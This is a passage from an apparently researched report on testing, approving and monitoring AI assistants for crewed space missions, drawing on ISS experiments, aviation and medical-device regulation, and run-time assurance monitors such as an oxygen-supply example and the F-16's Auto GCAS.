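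The developers still had to adapt GigaChat to the station's noise, its jargon and the crew's mixture of Russian and English, although Mail.ru had reported in April that GigaChat could already cope with all three. The background noise reaches about 60 decibels, according to *Российский космонавт рассказал о сложностях обучения ИИ для работы на МКС* (Воробьева, 2026). Ordinary conversation is about as loud, so a microphone at arm's length may pick up as much noise as speech. Echoes had caused similar trouble for Daphne-AT in HERA.

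In November 2026 GigaChat was still preparing reports, but Roscosmos planned to give it more tasks, according to Sputnik's *Use of AI at International Space Station to Be Expanded* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Роскосмос» расширит применение искусственного интеллекта на МКС* (2026) quotes an official who expects Russia's next station to be, in effect, a drone.

| System | Task | Authority | Reported use | Reported faults |
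|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMON and CIMON-2 | Conversation, instructions, photos | Moves around the cabin on request | 90-minute first session in 2018; further tests in 2020 | Trouble leaving music mode |
| Astrobee | Observation, technology tests, chores | Flies itself on tasks people choose | In service since 2019 | None given |
| Int-Ball and Int-Ball2 | Filming | Moves a camera under remote control | First model from 2017, second from 2023 | None given |
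| Robonaut 2 | Switch practice, airflow readings | Moves its arms under supervision | Aboard from 2011 to 2018 | Electrical faults |
| Wukong AI | Schedules and checklists | Advises | Preparation for one spacewalk in 2025 | None given |
| GigaChat | Logs, messages and reports | Drafts text | Aboard since November 2025 | Trouble with noise, jargon and mixed languages |

Other projects add little evidence so far. Booz Allen and Meta put a model called Space Llama on the ISS to help astronauts find technical information. Artemis I carried a version of Amazon's Alexa around the Moon in 2022, but had no crew. Tarre reports that NASA's medical assistant was still being tested on the ground in June 2026.

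### ASTREA

In one experiment, a language model influenced how a 16-core computer ran on the outside of the ISS's Columbus module. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025), the developer's paper, reports the measured results. Fifteen cores ran a heavy artificial workload, which heated them. A learned controller slowed them or switched them off to keep every temperature sensor below 57 °C while getting as much computing done as possible.

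The controller learned by trial and error, so it had to balance trying new actions against repeating those that had worked. A number called α set this balance, with a higher α meaning more experimenting. The language model, which ran on the remaining core, adjusted only α. It received a summary of how long the controller had stayed within the limit, how fast the temperature was changing and how often the temperature came within a degree of the limit. It then raised α, lowered it, set it to a middle range, left it alone or reset it. The controller kept running while the model generated its response.

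In the laboratory, the model reviewed α about once an hour. Temperature violations over 24 hours fell from an average of 89 with the controller alone to 51 with the model added. Some of the model's responses took more than eight minutes.

Temperatures change much faster in orbit. The station alternates between about 45 minutes of sunlight and 45 of shadow, and the computer had no fans. Mousist therefore shortened the review period to 15 minutes, the shortest he thought safe given the model's slow responses. The controller did worse with the model's help than without it. It did much better after Mousist lengthened the period to 90 minutes, the time the station takes to orbit Earth.

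| Average result in orbit | Controller alone | With model, 15-minute review | With model, 90-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature violations | 66 | 82 | 22 |
| Steps completed before a violation | 450 | 364 | 1,555 |
| Processor use | 40% | 23% | 48% |

Mousist attributes much of the first result to bad timing. With a 15-minute review and an eight-minute response, some of the data behind a new setting was 23 minutes old, and the station could have passed from shadow into sunlight in the meantime. The controller might then start trying new settings just when caution was needed. The 90-minute review worked better, even though the model was no faster, because each orbit is much like the one before and the model's advice was still relevant when it arrived.

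The ground tests had already revealed the slow responses, and the length of the orbit was known. The tests did not show the combined effect of the two because the laboratory's temperature changed only gradually. A test chamber that heated and cooled the computer every 90 minutes would probably have exposed the problem before launch. Tests of a crew assistant also need to match the speed of a real emergency. If a leak lowers the cabin pressure by 1 kilopascal a minute, advice that is eight minutes old is based on a pressure 8 kilopascals higher than the current one.

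The numbers are less certain than the explanation. Mousist does not state how many orbital runs he made, but averages such as 22.33 violations suggest three runs per setting. If so, the poor result with the 15-minute review could easily be due to chance, and the improvement with the 90-minute review has borderline statistical significance (p between about 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the test). Both settings are also compared with the same runs of the controller alone, so unusually warm or cool conditions during those runs would distort both comparisons.

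The correction also relies on a repeating cycle. A fire or a leak gives a slow model no similar earlier orbit to learn from.

### What station safety review covers

ASTREA could overheat only its own computer, which is the kind of limit that payload safety reviewers look for. Before a new device goes to the ISS, its developer must list the ways it could hurt the crew or damage the station, and show a safety panel how the design controls each one. The panel meets the developer several times between early design and delivery. As a rule, a hazard that could kill someone must stay under control after two failures, and a less severe one after one failure.

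A robot's stored energy is often a bigger danger than its movement. A 5 kg robot drifting at half a metre per second carries about 0.6 joules, roughly as much as a half-litre bottle of water that has fallen 13 cm. It could still hurt an eye or knock a switch, so designers limit its speed and add sensors such as CIMON's ultrasonic rangefinders. A 90-watt-hour laptop battery stores about 324,000 joules and can catch fire. CIMON used batteries from NASA's Astrobee project, so its developers probably didn't have to qualify new ones.

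Materials matter because the crew cannot let in fresh air. Plastics must resist burning and must not give off harmful vapours, and a broken screen must not release glass into the cabin. Reviewers also consider whether the device can send commands to other equipment, and what would stop a dangerous command. A safety panel would therefore treat a device that can issue commands very differently from one that only reads data. TASS reports that GigaChat's laptop would be integrated with the Russian part of the station, but does not specify which kind it would be.

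The easiest way for a developer to meet the requirement on commands is by not letting the AI issue any. Such an assistant could pass the review and still recommend the wrong repair, because checks of the tablet's battery, plastic and glass don't test its advice. CIMON's preparations on Earth included simulations, runs on an air-cushion table and brief periods of weightlessness in an aircraft. These are good tests of whether a robot will fly safely, but not of whether it gives sound advice.

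### What a clean record is worth

None of these accounts describes an injury or a dangerous command, but that offers reassurance only about the kinds of tasks the systems performed. Suppose GigaChat had drafted three reports a day during Kud-Sverchkov's eight months aboard, about 720 in total, with no dangerous errors. By the 3/n bound, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous errors in reports would be about 0.4 percent. The record includes no emergency diagnoses, so it sets no limit on the error rate for those.

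The systems also had people on Earth to back them up. An instructor interviewed by Bensch and colleagues expected station crews on a spacewalk to always prefer the mission control colleague they had trained with, and thought an AI would only add a risk of miscommunication. That preference is sensible near Earth, but it gives station crews little reason to test an assistant's advice seriously. Light use on the ISS is therefore a poor guide to how heavily a Mars crew would rely on an assistant.

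Unlike a Mars crew, a station crew can also be back on Earth within hours if a machine damages something they cannot repair. Of these systems, ASTREA came closest to controlling a ship's equipment when it adjusted α on a computer that no one's life depended on.

Testing on the station is still useful, because it revealed problems with noise, timing and hardware without endangering anyone. Flight reports would be more useful if they included hours of operation and the number of requests, wrong answers and times the crew gave up and called the ground. Without these figures, a programme cannot tell a reliable assistant from one that astronauts rarely use.

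## Approval methods from aviation and medicine

The safety review for new devices on the space station covers an AI assistant's battery and casing but not its advice. A Mars programme could borrow approval methods from aviation and medicine, which have gone furthest in writing rules for machine-learning systems that work beside professionals. Some of these methods would suit a crew of four, but others depend on thousands of aircraft, millions of patients, or a regulator who can withdraw a product soon after an accident.

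### Assurance levels and DO-178C

Aircraft engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. They assign the failure to one of five hazard classes, each with its own design assurance level, from A for a catastrophic failure to E for one with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorously the developer must build and check the function. For software, the requirements are in DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011.

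| Level | Effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour on an airliner | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | Every branch in the code |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | No requirement |
| E | None | None | No requirement |

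The hourly limits apply to a whole system, including its backups. For software, regulators accept evidence of careful work, including requirements tracing and code coverage, rather than requiring tests that show the limits are met. Butler and Finelli showed that such testing is infeasible at the strictest level.

Tracing links every requirement to the code that meets it, and every piece of code to a requirement. If an alarm must sound when carbon dioxide passes a limit, a reviewer can find the line of code that checks the level. Coverage shows which code the tests have run. If the alarm should sound only when carbon dioxide is high and the fan is running, a developer working at Level A needs at least three tests: one with both conditions true, and one for each condition being false while the other is true. Code that the tests never run suggests that a test is missing or that the code should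 not be there.

Neither method works for a trained network. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a network may consist of thousands of weights that do basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace a weight to a higher-level requirement. Coverage, by contrast, is too easy to achieve. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage and reveal almost nothing about the network's behaviour.

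### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must also meet its performance requirements and work on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) orders the work from requirements through data, training and installation to tests of the complete system.

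The table applies those steps to a small network that detects a failing carbon dioxide scrubber. The evidence column draws on the objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues list, and the last column shows where a language model would cause difficulty.

| Step | Evidence needed | Scrubber network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and operating limits | The task, the required performance and the conditions of use | Detects 99% of failures within ten minutes, with two to six people aboard | The crew can ask it about almost anything |
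| Data | Complete, representative and correctly labelled data, with separate sets for training and testing | Recordings made during sleep, exercise and with hatches closed | Another company chose the training text and may not disclose it |
| Training | A record from which auditors can trace how the developers made this version | The data, settings and software versions | The developer may keep the record confidential |
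| Verification of the model | Results on separate data, including noisy and unusual inputs, and a bound on errors with new inputs | Tests with drifting and missing sensors | Experts must judge free-text answers |
| Installation | Proof that conversion for the onboard computer does not make the model worse | Outputs compared before and after | Compression can change many of its answers |
| Verification in the system | Tests on the flight hardware with the equipment around it | Trials with a real scrubber and alarms | Trials must also include people following its advice |

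If testers draw n independent cases from the real conditions of use, and the model gets a share e of them wrong, its true error rate is at most e + √(ln 20 / 2n) with 95 percent confidence. For a model that errs in 1 percent of 10,000 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 2.2 percent. This bound applies only to the conditions tested, so testers have to set the operating limits first and then collect data that matches them.

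Learning assurance is one of the more promising methods for a Mars ship because developers finish nearly all of it before the system enters service, without needing a fleet. But it requires examples of the faults the network must recognise, and a new scrubber design may have failed only a few times. Engineers would therefore have to cause failures in a test chamber or simulate them, then show that the results resemble real failures.

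### The state of the rules

EASA sorts AI into levels by how it shares work with people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 as AI that assists a person with information or decisions. Level 2 AI decides or acts under human oversight, and Level 3 AI may work with little or no human intervention. An AI that advises a crew would normally be Level 1, and one that takes actions would be Level 2 or 3. These levels are separate from the assurance levels, so the failure of a Level 1 adviser can still be catastrophic.

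In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third version of its guidance paper, which adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which works from explicit facts and rules) and Level 3 systems (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

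Until those texts are final, EASA can approve early systems through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and will accept no systems with learned parts at assurance levels A or B. Language models fit these limits poorly because developers train them mainly to predict text and often refine them by reinforcement learning. The knowledge graph in Daphne-AT, the life-support assistant that researchers tested in HERA, is closer to the symbolic AI in the new draft.

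A joint committee of two standards bodies, the US-based SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, is writing the first international standard for AI in aircraft and air traffic equipment, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe limits similar to EASA's. The draft covers models that stay fixed after training on labelled examples, up to Level C. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard analysis assigns a higher level.

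The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The first edition will leave a large gap for a crew assistant because the committee excluded human factors and information security. A developer could therefore meet every objective in the standard without showing that the assistant helps anyone. EUROCAE is preparing separate reports on human factors and security.

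The FAA is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap keeps the existing requirement that equipment perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, and recommends starting with low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project in which Collins Aerospace built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and a bad one does little harm, so the FAA and Collins treated the network as Level D. They agreed on what evidence Collins would provide about its operating limits, training data and performance.

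The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which could in principle give testers the correct answer for any flight they chose. No algorithm can give the correct answer for an unexplained alarm on a spacecraft, so the case is a better precedent for replacing a known calculation than for diagnosing a new fault.

The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can check each version of a learned system before anyone uses it, but for a learning system they would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. A crew assistant could fall between the two if its weights stay fixed but its answers change as it collects notes on the crew's health and the ship's repairs. Approval would then have to cover both the model and how it uses those notes.

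### The hazard class and the 737 MAX

All this work depends on putting the function in the right hazard class. A life-support adviser whose mistake could kill the crew would belong at Level A, which the new standard excludes. Its developer would have a strong reason to argue that a failure would be no worse than "major" because the crew would catch any mistake. Boeing classified unwanted activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as major. One 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

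MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was conventional software that adjusted the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could bring down the aircraft.

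The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had simulated the unwanted tail movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. That failure also shakes the control column and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots in the accidents had to interpret several alarms at once. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic. Boeing later raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the same hazard class.

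Three crews encountered the fault in flight, and one recovered. The crew that recovered had an extra pilot in the cockpit and was flying the first aircraft the day before it crashed. Many pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

Developers of a crew assistant could make the same mistake by counting on astronauts to reject a false diagnosis. A programme should first set the hazard class as though the crew followed every recommendation. It could then give credit for the crew's checking, but only at the success rate crews had achieved in drills with the alarms sounding and the original sensor fault present. EASA makes the related point in its 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

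Regulators grounded nearly 400 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft within days of the second crash, and Boeing later changed the MCAS flight-control software to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. A Mars programme with a single ship would have no remaining ships to ground or fix after such an accident.

### Expanding the limits step by step

O'Connor, in *The Right Stuff for AI*, describes how test pilots begin testing a new aircraft in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions where engineers trust the design most. After taxi tests, the first flight may be only a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Each later flight goes a little faster or higher, and the results are used to set the limits for ordinary pilots.

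The method works because engineers can measure how close they are to danger. For example, they shake a wing slightly in flight and record how quickly the vibration dies away. If the vibration lasts longer at each higher speed, they can estimate the speed at which it would grow until the wing breaks, and they stay well below that speed.

An assistant's tasks can't be ordered on a scale like airspeed, so an assistant that handles kidney stones perfectly may still miss a leaking aorta. O'Connor, a former flight-test engineer, acknowledges that an AI's envelope is more complex than an aircraft's and that the same input can produce different outputs. He sees this as a reason for continued testing and clear limits on use.

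Testers could still expand an assistant's permissions in small steps. They might first let it look up procedures, then diagnose single faults on a simulator, and then diagnose faults that occur together. At each step they would need new cases that look familiar but require a different answer, because a good record on the previous step predicts little about performance on such cases. They would also have to set the pass mark before seeing the results.

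Gradual expansion also depends on being able to retreat. A test pilot who feels an unexpected vibration can slow down and land, and engineers can spend a month studying the data. Crews in low Earth orbit can similarly hand a diagnosis over to Houston. A Mars crew can withdraw the assistant's permissions but cannot postpone an emergency, so the programme should complete the riskier steps of the expansion before departure.

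### Licensing an AI crew member

Aviation regulators also approve human pilots, whom they judge by experience and test performance rather than by inspecting how their brains work. An airline pilot in the United States normally needs 1,500 hours of flying, passes written and practical tests, and must qualify separately on each type of large aircraft. Examiners then retest the pilot regularly. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, explored in a 2019 book chapter how such examinations might be adapted to autonomous systems. A licence for an AI crew member could name the ship and the tasks it covers, and expire unless the system passed further tests.

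A licence examination tests only a few skills, and the examiner infers much of the rest. If a person can land in a crosswind and handle an engine failure, the examiner can reasonably assume that they also know smoke matters and that a steady reading may mean an instrument has frozen. These inferences rest on long experience of how human abilities go together. They are less reliable for an AI, which can pass the same test and still fail at something no qualified pilot would get wrong.

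In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues tested three language models on ten written medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. A crew medical officer would have more training than these users, but may not be a doctor.

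A licence in the AI's name could also blur who must answer for an error. The FAA states in its roadmap that AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", and that the people who design and maintain it remain accountable. It also warns that treating a system as a person can lead pilots to expect human-like malfunctions, a mistake that such a licence could encourage.

Recurrent testing is still worth borrowing from airlines, which often assess a whole cockpit crew during a realistic simulated flight, including how the pilots share work and correct one another. A space programme could do the same with four astronauts and their AI assistant, and approve that combination for named tasks. This needs a simulator and examiners rather than a fleet, and the crew could run shorter versions during the voyage. The result would apply only to that crew and model, so the programme would have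 to repeat the assessment if it changed either.

### Clinical and silent trials

Medicine relies more than aviation on observing how a product affects patients. Developers of medical AI first test the system on stored records and scans. The best evidence then comes from a randomised trial, which compares patients whose clinicians use the AI with similar patients whose clinicians do not. The trial also measures the effect of how people react to the AI's advice, which tests on stored data do not.

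Such trials can need very many participants. The Swedish MASAI trial divided 105,934 women between ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, and screening supported by AI. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed that cancers appeared between screening rounds in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The screening may have missed these cancers. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but 175 such cancers were too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the lower rate.

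A Mars crew could never provide a sample like that. Space physicians often cite a rate of about 0.06 serious medical emergencies per person per year, based partly on isolated groups on Earth. At that rate, a crew of four would average 0.66 emergencies in 1,000 days. If the assistant handled one well, the programme would learn very little about its safety. The clinical evidence has to come from patients on Earth, with separate studies of how weightlessness and the ship's limited supplies change the right treatment.

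Hospitals also run silent trials, in which the AI receives live data but clinicians do not see its output, so its mistakes cannot affect anyone's care. Researchers later compare its answers with what happened to the patients. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes such a trial for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants had a blocked kidney.

Their model had scored 0.90 on earlier data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but it scored 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A similar change in file format between a ground laboratory and a spacecraft would be easy to overlook, and it could make a model fail even if it had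 passed every earlier test.

The space station would be a good place for a silent trial of a fault-diagnosis assistant. The assistant could read live telemetry and record its diagnoses while flight controllers worked as usual. Engineers would then compare its answers with what the controllers eventually found. At the station's average rates, a five-year trial would cover about 145 Class 2 alarms, which require immediate action, and eight or nine urgent incidents. If the assistant gave no dangerous answer to any of the alarms, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate for similar alarms would be about 2 percent. If it gave none in eight urgent incidents, the limit for similar incidents would still be 31 percent.

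A silent trial cannot show how astronauts would respond to the advice, so it could not replace the crew experiments. It also depends on experts who can establish the right answer, and near Earth the control centre has them. On the way to Mars, hiding the assistant's output would deprive the crew of help when they needed it.

### When a model moves to a new site

The best-known warning comes from an older model that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model on the same scale, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a score of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert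 in 18 percent of all stays. Some of the drop in score may be due to a different definition of sepsis.

A later Michigan study (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) suggested a further cause, which is that the model seems to have relied on doctors' own actions, such as ordering a test. Its score fell to roughly the level of guessing when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these results do not describe the current product.

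The same weakness could affect an assistant trained on space station records. When controllers in Houston suspect a leak, they may ask for extra pressure readings, and a model could learn to treat those requests as a sign of a leak. On a Mars ship, the requests would not come in time. Testers should remove the controllers' actions from the records and check whether the model can still find the fault.

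More recent evidence shows that a language model can help clinicians at several sites. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an assistant that flagged possible mistakes made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had to coach staff to use the assistant, and the study did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, helped run the study, so independent replication would be valuable.

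All 15 clinics belonged to one company and treated similar patients. A spacecraft is more remote and has few drugs, no laboratory and patients whose bodies have adapted to weightlessness. The Nairobi result supports testing such an assistant for a crew, but it may not reduce errors there as it did in the clinics.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Developers may need to update a medical AI as they collect more data. Requiring a new application for each update would slow fixes to known weaknesses, but unrestricted updates could make the original approval unreliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which it reviews together with the device. Companies can then make the updates described in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

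A plan has three parts, which describe the intended changes, set out how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The second part specifies the data, the retraining method, the pass marks and how the update will reach users. If an update passes, the company can release it without a new application. The company must not release a failed update under the plan, and a change that the plan does not cover may need a new review.

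For a crew's ultrasound assistant, the plan might allow retraining to reduce blurred images, provided the new version misses no more serious conditions than the old one on 3,000 stored scans. It might exclude any change that lets the assistant recommend drugs. Managers and medical experts could agree on these terms before launch, when they have time to think. The plan would also stop a programme from lowering the pass mark because the crew is waiting for an update.

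The method carries over well for repairs that engineers can test on Earth with an exact copy of the onboard system. It helps less with faults that appear only in flight, because four astronauts generate little new data. Retraining a language model can change any of its answers, so the plan for such a model would also need a broad set of tests for dangerous answers.

### Monitoring after approval

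Some problems are too rare to show up in any trial. Manufacturers must therefore report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days, and the agency or the company can recall a faulty device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

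Reporting has weaknesses even on Earth. In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's main database of adverse events and concluded that it was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices. Unlike a broken pump, a wrong suggestion may leave no visible trace, and a doctor who followed it may never learn that it contributed to the patient's death. Low numbers of reports are therefore weak evidence that a medical AI is safe.

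Monitoring also needs many users. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 consultations. A hospital network that consults it a million times can expect about ten such answers and may notice a pattern. A Mars crew with 10,000 consultations has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing even one, and that one could be fatal. Experts on the ground could review the crew's records and send a warning, but it would help only if the mistake had not already caused harm.

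People outside the crew could help test the assistant. If 100 remote clinics each consulted it 30 times a day, they would reach 284,000 consultations in just over three months, the number the earlier calculation required for an assistant whose answers nobody checks. Experts would have to follow up every case, and clinic cases would rarely resemble problems on a damaged spacecraft. The clinics would also have to use the version intended for flight rather than a larger, frequently updated one.

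## Safeguards and monitoring during the mission

An AI assistant that passed every test before launch could still give a Mars crew a dangerous answer, and a correction from Earth might arrive too late. The crew therefore needs onboard safeguards to limit the harm. The most developed of these is run-time assurance, which suits valves, robots and other equipment with measurable limits, but diagnoses and conversations need different safeguards.

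### How run-time assurance works

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic arrangement. A primary controller, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks the proposal and the current state of the equipment against fixed limits. If the action is safe, the monitor passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it hands control to a backup or changes the action just enough to make it safe.

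Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to repeat that work each time the AI changes. The backup can be much simpler than the AI because it only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety (*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, 2026).

The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. For a robot moving through a cabin, this means braking while there is still room to stop. If the robot can decelerate at *a* m/s², its highest safe speed at a distance *d* from an obstacle is √(2*ad*). With *a* = 0.1, that is 0.4 m/s at 80 cm and 0.2 m/s at 20 cm.

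### An AI that controls the oxygen supply

Suppose an AI controls the oxygen in a 100-cubic-metre cabin with four people aboard. Engineers measure oxygen by its partial pressure, the part of the total air pressure that comes from oxygen, which is about 21 kilopascals (kPa) at sea level. In this example, they set a lower limit of 19.5 kPa so that the crew can breathe, and an upper limit of 23 kPa to reduce the risk of fire.

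1. The AI proposes a target of 22 kPa to help an astronaut with a lung infection.
2. The monitor confirms that the target is within the range the AI may choose from, 20 to 22 kPa. It would reject 24 kPa immediately.
3. The AI opens the supply valve, which can raise the level by at most 0.1 kPa a minute. The monitor reads a separate oxygen sensor every minute.
4. The level passes 22 kPa, but the AI leaves the valve open. When the reading reaches 22.3 kPa, the monitor takes control away from the AI.
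5. The backup closes the valve. It then works like a thermostat, opening the valve below 20.5 kPa and closing it above 21.5, until an astronaut has found the cause and reset the system.

The switching point of 22.3 kPa comes from a simple rule. If *r* is the sensor reading, *v* the fastest possible rise, *t* the total delay and *e* the largest sensor error, the monitor must switch when

*r* + *vt* + *e* ≥ 23

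The delay here is four minutes: one between readings, two for the gas to mix and one for the valve to close. The level could rise by 0.4 kPa in that time, and the sensor could be off by 0.3 kPa, so the monitor must switch when the reading is 0.7 kPa below the limit.

According to *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023), a monitor that takes readings too rarely may react too late. If this monitor took a reading every ten minutes, the delay would be 13 minutes and the switching point would have to be 21.4 kPa, which would cause it to interrupt normal operation.

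An open valve raises the level from 21 kPa to the upper limit of 23 kPa in 20 minutes, so the backup has to act by itself. If the AI wrongly closes the valve, the crew's breathing lowers the level by only about 0.1 kPa an hour. It takes 15 hours to reach the lower limit, so an alarm gives the crew plenty of time to respond.

The protection also depends on the hardware. If the valve sticks open, the backup's command does nothing, so the ship needs a second shut-off valve. A sensor that reads too low could also mislead the monitor, which is a reason to add one of a different type.

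A command can also be safe today but harmful over the whole mission. If the cabin has a slow leak, the AI might keep the oxygen level normal by releasing an extra half-kilogram a day. Every release would pass the monitor's checks, but the crew would lose 300 kg in 600 days. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a similar problem in cars by checking whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to finish the trip. A ship's monitor could compare the oxygen left in the tanks with the days remaining.

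### The F-16's record

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a human pilot as the primary controller. The system, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), uses GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

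Hobbs and colleagues recount how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor could see the danger and had no signal delay, but he could not help an unconscious pilot.

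The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory helped develop the system, but some of the rescues are hard to dispute. Popular Science reports that two pilots in 2020 were unconscious when the system took over, so neither could have started the recovery. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 development flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the 3/n bound puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.18 percent.

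The designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. In a study of its development and use, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To decide how late a recovery should begin, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. An oxygen monitor that often interrupted the AI needlessly could lose a crew's trust in the same way.

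The F-16 is a favourable case because the ground does not move and one manoeuvre prevents most collisions with it. Auto GCAS can also fail along with the equipment it protects. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in a crash in South Korea, a partial electrical failure began 11 seconds after take-off and disabled both the navigation system and Auto GCAS. A ship's monitor should therefore have its own power supply as well as its own sensors.

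### Evidence from spacecraft

Experience in space is much more limited. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight in which a neural network chose where a small satellite should point. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its target and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, tests with the satellite's processor exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands.

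The team also built a "watchdog", a statistical model that predicts from the network's internal activity whether it will meet its requirements. When they applied it to data from the flight, its prediction began to worsen at about 900 seconds, and the satellite moved too far from its target at about 1,250 seconds. A warning of almost six minutes could be very useful, but this is only one example, and the network was right to turn away from the target because it was avoiding the Sun. The team left the results for the safety monitor itself to a later paper.

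| System | What it constrains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | An aircraft's path towards the ground | Regular service since 2014 |
| Astrobee path planner | A path suggested by a neural network | Experiment on the International Space Station |
| ASTROS monitor | A spacecraft's line of sight | Test platform on the ground |
| Satellite watchdog | Nothing; it only predicts failures | Data from one flight |
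| Glass Box | Power, temperature, battery charge, collision risk and more | Specification and simulation |
| GURU for nuclear reactors | A reactor's operating limits | Partly still a research goal |

*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) describes the Astrobee and ASTROS tests and points out that the ASTROS guarantee depends on assumptions about how the spacecraft moves, how strongly outside forces disturb it and what its actuators can do. If a cargo bag is heavier than the monitor was designed for, the robot may need more distance to stop.

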